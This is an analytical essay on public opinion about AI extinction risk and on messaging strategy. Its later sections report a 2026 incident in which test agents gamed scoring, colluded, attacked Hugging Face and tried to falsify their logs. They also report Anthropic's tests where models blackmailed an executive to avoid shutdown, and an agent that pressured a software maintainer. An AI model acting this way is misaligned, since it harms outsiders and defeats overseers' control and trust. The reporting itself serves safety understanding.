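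It is disputed whether an open list is the right measure. It excludes people who think AI could easily kill everyone but rank it fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. Prompting people gives higher figures. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose AI or robots. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which put an open question to 1,452 British adults, takes the sensible view that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. An open question shows which risks come to mind, and a list which ones people will accept once somebody has mentioned them.

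In the discussion of its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory defended its open question as fairer than asking for explicit probabilities. One reader thought that if a quarter of the public put AI among the top three threats to human survival, the awareness campaign had almost achieved its aim.

People can be aware of AI risk and still be indifferent to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. When asked directly, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI.

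## Catastrophe against present-day harm: what worries people and what moves them to act

Some critics argue that extinction warnings leave people with less concern for those AI is already harming. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. For campaigners who fear extinction, the problem is that the warnings have too little effect. Many people accept them and then do nothing, like the voters in Jain's poll who expected AI to end humanity but ranked other issues higher. Some of these campaigners now think they should talk about jobs or children instead.

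### Who objected to extinction talk in 2023, and why

The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the costs and biases of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards imaginary machine minds.

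They also objected to where the letter put the blame. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, a story about a machine that escapes its makers excuses the makers. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities suited supporters of the institute that published it, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

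That June, *Nature*'s editors published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar* that they compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought such talk helped technology firms, because a machine that sounds all-powerful attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. In *Scientific American* that summer, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained that too much published AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding.

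Most of these reasons are about institutions: how regulators spend their time, whose research they trust and which companies gain. The claim that ordinary people become less worried about present harms is only one part of the complaint, but it is the easiest to test.

Price, a philosopher, answered *Nature* with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and a threat to the whole species should be at least that unlikely before people dismiss it. An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that some of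 the people claiming them are leading scientists. This is a good argument for taking extinction seriously, but it doesn't show that attention to extinction takes nothing away from present-day harms. Price accepted that time and money are limited and thought this was a reason to study both kinds of risk together.

### What catastrophe headlines did to worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary people from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. In the main groups, each participant saw five headlines with the articles' opening lines. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present harms such as bias, and a third only about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten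 real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

In their first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that people's answers might partly reflect how bad each outcome would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, in separate questions, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they put all the questions to another 4,800 Americans.

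People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, even when they had just read catastrophe headlines. The headlines did have an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time, and mostly they did not:

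| Question about present harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Are they likely within ten years? (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Are they likely within ten years? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
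| How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if no headline changed anybody's mind.

The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the unadjusted P-value implies that the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. A small drop remains possible, but one as large as 0.42 is hard to reconcile with that result.

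When told to suppose the outcome had occurred, participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms. Someone who seriously pictured the end of humanity would presumably rate it much higher than biased software. Perhaps the scale was too short to show the difference, or perhaps people did not take the catastrophe literally.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had probably ran against her findings. The post concludes that worries about AI generally add to each other. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that the long-term discussion does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

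Her caution is sensible, because the experiments measured opinions right after a single set of headlines, and a year of alarming coverage might have a different effect. Rating scales also let people rate every danger highly, while a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Gebru, Mitchell and the editors of *Nature* were mostly worried about choices of that kind. Testing their claim would require tracking what legislators, journalists or funders drop when they take up extinction risk.

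### Eighteen messages in competition

Campaigners want to know what people will do as well as what worries them. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to take actions such as signing a petition or writing to a politician. The 18 messages were similar in length, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

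They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people pick the most and the least compelling message from small sets. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four messages chosen at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, divide by the number of times it appeared, and multiply by 100. These figures are invented to show the calculation:

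| Invented message | Times shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could take your job" | 3,500 | 1,225 | 525 | +20 |
| "AI could end humanity" | 3,500 | 525 | 1,225 | −20 |
| A message that divides people | 3,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A message nobody notices | 3,500 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The method's great advantage over a rating scale is that it stops people from calling everything important. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero however good or bad the messages are. A message that scored −20 usually lost to the others, but it might still have persuaded plenty of people who read it alone. The score also doesn't distinguish a message that some people love and others hate from one that everybody ignores.

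Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. The three messages about children were also the most consistent, all doing about equally well. Weapons did modestly well, while people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

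Each theme had only three messages, so one bad result could lower the whole theme's score. This happened with a mental health message written in the voice of a user whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues still conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, because jobs and children did well under every tactic they tried. That conclusion is reasonable for the top of the ranking but less certain for the bottom, where better wording might have moved a theme up a place or two.

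### A British trial with a real petition

Asking people what would make them act is easier than observing what they do, but it gives weaker evidence. Climate researchers have tried observing people directly. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The experiment tested whether urgent, directive messages or polite invitations drew more engagement.

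Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure whether concern about AI leads people to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website that matches donors with projects, it described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern and their willingness to act. It planned to show different harms to different people, ask what they intended to do, and give them chances to act, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It also acknowledged that a message that worked in an experiment could fail in an actual campaign.

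The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post urging campaigners to begin with familiar harms, reports that the lab randomised participants, preregistered its plans and measured willingness to act after people had spent time reading. On the index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

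An index like this is relative. The 14 doesn't mean that 14% of the people who read about extinction did something, or that they were one-seventh as likely to sign. The founder's post gives no separate signature rate for each harm, so we can't tell whether the harms at the top and bottom of the index led to very different behaviour. Signing a petition for AI regulation is also a modest request, and someone who does it after five minutes of reading about water use may not turn up to a meeting.

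The founder thinks events outside the laboratory match the ranking. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't quite fair, because marching takes much more effort than signing a petition, and a local planning dispute gives people something they can win. The founder admits that most opponents of data centres are protesting about their bills, the noise and the landscape, not AI in the abstract.

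### Why the two rankings differ

Jobs ranked first in the American test, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental message. British participants responded much more strongly to environmental harm than to jobs. Without the environment, the two rankings are very similar, with jobs above relationships or children and extinction last. Relationships and children are different themes, however, and the founder suspects that relationship harms would have done better in Britain if the material had been about children.

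Other differences may matter too. Americans compared single sentences side by side and predicted their own behaviour. Britons spent time reading about a harm, and their study included a real chance to act. The news had also changed between October and March. The founder reports that the number of American community groups organising against data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. Social Change Lab noticed that the news influenced its participants. Their written comments showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week when a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images peaked.

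Themes also rank differently by how much they worry people and by how well they move people to act. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the researchers behind the American message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), yet jobs did better in both tests of what would make people act. The three-point difference is small, but a campaigner who relied on the survey would have chosen relationships over jobs.

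Seismic also tried to find the people most likely to act. It asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, combined the answers that tended to go together, and used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups. It then picked out five groups whose members were worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend approaching two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" feel their jobs are fairly safe but worry about society and future generations. This advice is plausible, but Seismic chose these groups because they already cared and acted. No experiment has shown that a message about jobs moves them more than anyone else.

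### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's poor results to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and lacking a personal connection. They call this reasoning "inferential" because they have no direct experiments on AI, but their own results and a few other studies allow a rough check.

Of the possible explanations, terror management theory fits worst. It holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and reject the message. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, and they outperformed messages about existential risk, inequality and mental health. When participants in the focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. If reminders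 of death were enough to make a message fail, these themes should also have done poorly. People may avoid thinking about their own death more than about other people's, but a nuclear or biological weapon could kill the reader too.

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, is well studied. If an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months, the rate FutureSearch reported in 2026, it will reach 64 hours after two years. Someone who saw it go from one hour to two and expects another hour every four months will predict seven hours. This bias could well explain why *AI 2027* feels unrealistic, and in Alexander's 2016 experiment readers were most doubtful about a rapid jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. It explains the message test less well, because someone who underestimates AI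 progress should also underestimate how many jobs AI will take, yet jobs ranked first in that test.

The explanation from personal experience fits the evidence better, but only in a loose form. People seem to need a person they can picture, though it doesn't have to be themselves. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about an AI risk. The story featured either one victim or statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern about AI, but the stories with a victim, who was someone other than the reader, increased it significantly more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that the vividness explained the difference. Similarly, the messages about children appealed to people without children,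 who ranked the theme second, and the World Guardians worry about society even though they expect to keep their own jobs.

The founder reports that in the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others. It is easier to be angry with a company that raises your electricity bill than about extinction, which has not happened and which many people doubt will happen. The founder adds that a disaster with no survivors leaves nobody to rescue and gives the audience no role. These findings are correlations, however, and people who were already going to sign may have been angrier.

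A much simpler explanation is that most people don't act to prevent human extinction from AI because they don't think it will happen. Participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi rated it as less likely than present harms, and many people who told Rethink Priorities they disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement said that other problems mattered more. To separate disbelief from avoidance, researchers would have to compare people who give the same estimate of the risk and see whether extinction messages still do worse among them. Some voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely and still ranked it low, which suggests that disbelief is only part of the explanation.

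### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

Campaigners quote very different figures for public concern about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60% of the population in various polls. The founder writes that Seismic found concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking more about catastrophe. Both cite Seismic's research, so the use of different pollsters doesn't fully explain the gap.

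Seismic ran its five-country survey only once, in June 2025, so the fall from 67% must be measured against an earlier poll. Unless the question and countries were the same in both polls, differences in wording or sample may explain some or all of the drop. These effects can be large. For example, people who choose their main concerns from a list will name loss of control less often than people who answer a yes-or-no question about it.

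Neither figure reliably shows the trend. Trippenbach and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed, since some polls suggest declining concern about AI harms while others show growing worry about particular ones, such as job loss and deepfakes. The Existential Risk Observatory's survey is a better measure of change because it keeps its question the same. It shows more Americans naming AI as a possible cause of extinction, though people can name a danger without being concerned about it.

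### Campaigning on jobs when you fear extinction

If a campaigner worries mainly about extinction but jobs are what move people, is it honest to campaign on jobs? Soares, who wants people to state their worst fear plainly, thinks audiences notice when a speaker's stated concern doesn't match the proposal. The founder is more relaxed about alliances with people who have different concerns, and writes of opponents of data centres: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

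One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks extinction risk is massively overblown and helps AI companies with their marketing. This reader would not join a movement devoted solely to extinction, but would join one about harms that are plainly visible now. The founder would have lost this recruit by talking about extinction. But the same reader might feel used on learning that the organisers cared mainly about extinction and saw visible harms as a way to draw people in.

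A campaigner who thinks AI threatens both jobs and human survival isn't lying by talking only about jobs, just as a doctor who worries about several effects of smoking can begin with the one a patient cares about. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME in August 2023, argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Anyone who believes that can sincerely campaign on present harms, both to reduce those harms and to help prevent extinction. It would be deceptive to campaign on job losses while privately expecting them to be minor, or to hide the larger aim when asked about it. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, so they can hardly be accused of hiding anything.

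Everyday examples can also mislead by making a harm seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm partly because of the availability heuristic, our tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that Raine's death may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are, but they consider such stories relevant "regardless of how common they may be". A speaker who wants to be accurate can tell the story and also give what is known about how often such deaths occur.

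A jobs campaign that hid its concern about extinction would invite suspicion about its motives, much as the editors of *Nature* accused people who warn about extinction of serving the technology companies. Campaigners may also lose less support than they expect by stating that concern openly. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Americans supported six AI policies, including an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

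### Would rules against near harms cover larger ones?

Starting with familiar harms is a sensible strategy against extinction only if the resulting rules reach beyond those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues think they can. They compare AI with the environment, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political subject, though they offer this as a way of thinking about the problem rather than a prediction. They list several measures that public anger about suicides linked to chatbots might produce and that could later apply to catastrophic risks. They also warn that politicians may settle for a shallow measure, such as an age limit.

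Some of these rules would carry over much better than others. This table's right-hand column is a judgement about how each would work, because there is little experience to base it on.

| Rule | Near harm that could prompt it | Use against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | A chatbot encourages a child's self-harm | The legal power carries over, but the tests would have to be quite different, and systems used only inside a company could escape them |
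| Independent audits | Hiring software rejects Black applicants more often | Gives outsiders access and experience |
| Legal liability | A family sues after a death | Encourages care, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A company hides evidence of harm to users | Carries over almost unchanged |
| Age limits on chatbots | Children grow attached to AI companions | Almost none |
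| Limits on data centres | Higher water and power bills | May slow AI development, but says nothing about how systems behave |

The themes that best mobilise people may not lead to the most useful rules. Environmental harm topped the British index, but its natural remedies concern water, power and planning permission. Job losses lead most naturally to retraining, taxes or benefits, none of which would help people keep control of an AI system. Child safety is more closely connected to control, because it raises the question of whether a developer can predict and limit what its product will do.

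Public anger doesn't always lead to interest in rules either. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, after a man in Belgium killed himself, and again in October 2024, after the news about Setzer. Neither jump brought the interest in AI regulation that followed the coverage of Raine in 2025. By then, reporters and politicians may have begun to see a pattern.

California offers an early test of the idea that narrow rules will grow into broad ones. In 2025 its legislature passed the first state law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The founder cites both laws as signs that regulation is growing. They are better evidence against the distraction hypothesis, since one legislature passed laws on both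 subjects in the same year. They don't show that the chatbot law led to SB 53, because SB 53 followed SB 1047, a vetoed bill that was already about catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws for the most advanced systems, and Illinois requires an independent audit every year. None of the three states requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model, which the founder considers the most important safeguard. The founder also describes the idea that narrow rules will grow into broad ones as the least proven part of the argument and the part most worth testing.

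## Real incidents and laboratory demonstrations as examples

A speaker who finds paperclips too strange and hiring software too far from catastrophe can instead describe a real event that resembles the catastrophe story on a small scale. People who worry about AI call such an event a warning shot, because it does limited damage and alerts others to something worse. For years they had few such examples to offer an ordinary audience. The boat-racing program harmed nobody, and the deaths linked to chatbots did not involve machines working together against the wishes of the people in charge. A much closer example came in July 2026.

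### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Much of this traffic was about how to get a passing score by cheating. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They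 succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

The incident resembles a takeover story in that machines cooperated without permission, hid what they were doing and harmed an outsider. It differs in that the agents were aiming for a good test score, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. The attack also rested on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would check how the agents had obtained their answers. Within hours they had found answers that would have passed, and as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The incident probably counts as a deviation, the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed for loss of control, although deviations are supposed to be fairly easy to contain and this one involved a break-in at another company that lasted days.

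Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the incident "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety". The company published its own technical report in late August, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A speaker facing an audience that distrusts campaigners can therefore cite the main facts from the company that has most reason to be embarrassed by them.

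Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

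### Two rounds of dial tests

That summer, the research firm Engagious used dial tests to measure how ordinary Americans responded to the incident. Participants in a dial test turn a dial up when they like what they are hearing and down when they don't. Researchers average the settings moment by moment to see which sentences won people over or lost them. Engagious ran the tests in focus groups, so participants also discussed what they had heard. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

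In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious had planned to start with harms people already knew, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern to carry over similarly, but among conservatives too little of it did.

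Engagious then took out the three executives and put in a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, participants of both political leanings found the future risks plausible. Most had never heard of the incident, although it had been in the news since July, and many were horrified. The script that worked ran in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
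2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face break-in.
3. Future problems: people who use AI to cause a catastrophe, people who use it to control others, and finally AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Remedies, such as government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips.

The incident also led participants to bring up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Campaigners have long feared comparisons with films, and Tegmark complained about newspapers that encouraged them. But here the films seem to have helped people understand a real event, whereas in the 2010s film robots often illustrated events that had not happened. The new script had partly prompted the participants by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood.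 Engagious thinks this admission gave them a familiar reference point.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

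The change between rounds is the most direct evidence so far that a real incident can do what a warning cannot. It is still weak evidence. Nobody assigned people at random to hear one script or the other, and no group in August heard the old script for comparison. Engagious also changed more than one thing:

| Part of the script | Round one, July | Round two, August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
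| Effect on people's minds | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

The second change probably helped, because participants who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber, and the new line scored much better. Even in the first row, Engagious made two changes, adding an incident and removing three businessmen. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some conservatives might have warmed to any script that left such businessmen out.

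Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but doesn't give dial scores or the number of participants. It doesn't name a client, but its account reads like work for people who want regulation, since it describes how "we argued" that participants should be worried. Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side. Participants found it weak, but someone who believed it might have written a better one.

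### The blackmail test

Before July 2026, speakers who wanted a real example of an AI behaving badly usually had to take one from a laboratory. The most famous came from *Agentic misalignment*, research that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. *Agentic misalignment* describes a fictional company where an AI model handles the email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and that he will shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. In the best-known version, Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him in 96 of 100 runs.

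The story spread quickly, and critics soon said that Anthropic had staged it. David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the charge on television in 2026. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he calls the study irresponsible and says that the researchers changed the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that the model was following instructions.

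Sacks is right that the experiment was staged, and Anthropic had said so at the start. Its researchers revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They removed honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. They also acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that finds an affair in a short pile of emails may use it because stories usually include such details for a reason.

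Sacks's other two claims go too far. If blackmail had been the only logical result, every model should have chosen it, but GPT-4o did so in only 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs. The tuning also explains less than Sacks suggests, because Anthropic had tuned the prompts on its own models, yet several models from other companies resorted to blackmail in around 80% of runs or more. In control versions, with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anybody.

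In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who spent months reporting on Anthropic, described a subtler objection to the blackmail scenario, that Claude recognised a kitschy corporate thriller and acted out its role. He said the company largely agrees but is not reassured, because a model that continues stories can do real damage if it has real powers and mistakes the world for a story. He also mentioned a pseudonymous critic who rebuilt the scenario under more realistic conditions to show that Claude was only acting, but found just as much blackmail.

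In an Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It stated that the situation was real in about a fifth of 500 runs, and it blackmailed in 55% of those. When it stated that it was in a test, it blackmailed in 6.5% of runs. If the model misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as fictional, one would expect more blackmail when it said it was in a test. But Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

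Other defenders accept that the test was artificial but dispute what critics conclude from that. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that such a test shows that a behaviour can occur and under what conditions, and was never meant to show what a model usually does. Some critics blamed the prompt's wording, and thezvi replies in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that people will give models prompts like this "as a matter of course".

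Anthropic also had an audience in mind. A member of its alignment-science team told Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Designing a demonstration to be memorable is not dishonest, and crash tests are designed that way too. But the remark will make it easier for a sceptic to believe Sacks, so a speaker does better to mention the staging before somebody else does.

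Sacks added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory in the year since. Anthropic had said the same of its own and other companies' models when it published the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that comes fairly close. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was not blackmail, because the agent had no secret to threaten him with, but it put real pressure on a real person.

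### What one event can prove

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. Since July 2026, a sceptic can no longer reasonably doubt that AI agents would band together without permission and attack a company, and the participants in the second dial test were right to find this kind of danger more plausible than before.

Estimating a probability from these examples is much harder. The blackmail figures don't help, because they measure how often a model misbehaves in a scene that researchers had tuned to make it misbehave. Lynch and colleagues give the same warning about their newer tests, in which they were searching for interesting failures. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face don't give a rate either. They were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched, but they were reading one another's messages, so the attack was closer to one event that spread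 than to 700 separate decisions.

An incident can still change a reasonable person's estimate of catastrophe, but how much depends on what she expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts the chance at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks a break-in like this is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, her odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she thinks careless testing makes such break-ins equally likely in both worlds, her estimate should stay at 10%. People disagree about which assumption is right, and the transcripts don't settle it.

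Some of what she would need to know comes only from a longer investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants answered after such events, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

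People drew very large conclusions before then. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by an investigator, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes a notice about a newspaper column that quotes a commentator who feared a "full-blown AI takeover within months". Both are forecasts that may turn out to be right, but the break-in doesn't prove either of them.

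### Retellings and corrections

Unlike a thought experiment, a real incident has facts that can be reported wrongly, and the first account is usually revised. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test and complained that few people seemed ready to face what it meant. A month later, the investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Engagious held its last session six days before the investigators' report appeared, so the participants who were horrified had heard an earlier account.

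The blackmail test changed in the retelling as well. Fortune (2025) reported the 96% and went on to describe DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, apparently because Anthropic's first chart showed only five models. A speaker who sets these retellings beside the original reports will find errors by people on several sides:

| Retelling | Original finding |
|---|---|
| Platformer: agents broke in to steal the answers | Mainly to understand the scoring |
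| Axios: thousands of agents used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Fortune: the lowest blackmail rate was 79% | Four of the 16 models were at 15% or below |
| *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*: all models above 80% | Between 0% and 96% |
| A guest quoted by Fox Business: every model got into systems it had no authority to enter | Anthropic had given the models access to the emails |

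Even with these corrections, the original finding isn't trivial, because twelve hundred agents are enough to worry about. But Sacks was answering the guest in the last row, a company adviser, Betsy Atkins, and her exaggeration made his job easier. Once he had pointed out how artificial the test was, viewers had little reason to look for the parts of the finding that survive his criticism.

It is hard to say how much a correction reduces trust. The experiment on hyped technology news measured the effect of hype, not of finding out about it later. Accurate examples also go out of date. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, so a speaker who says in late 2026 that Claude blackmails people 96% of the time is describing a model from 2025.

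### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

If the break-in affected the country as it did the focus groups, polls should show a change after July. In 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory recorded a rise in the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction. This is the best sign of such a change, but AI also became much more capable over those months.

In September, a Quinnipiac poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence against a large shift in opinion after the incident, though someone may fear rogue agents and still like what AI does for her at work. Quinnipiac's March release had already reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good, so opinion was souring before the incident.

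The September poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording makes it easy to agree, and without an earlier poll asking the same question, we can't tell what changed over the summer. Other polls that autumn have the same limits. Bull (2026) reported that in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and CBS News (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July, repeating some questions from February and March. Its results may be a better baseline if it asks those questions again.

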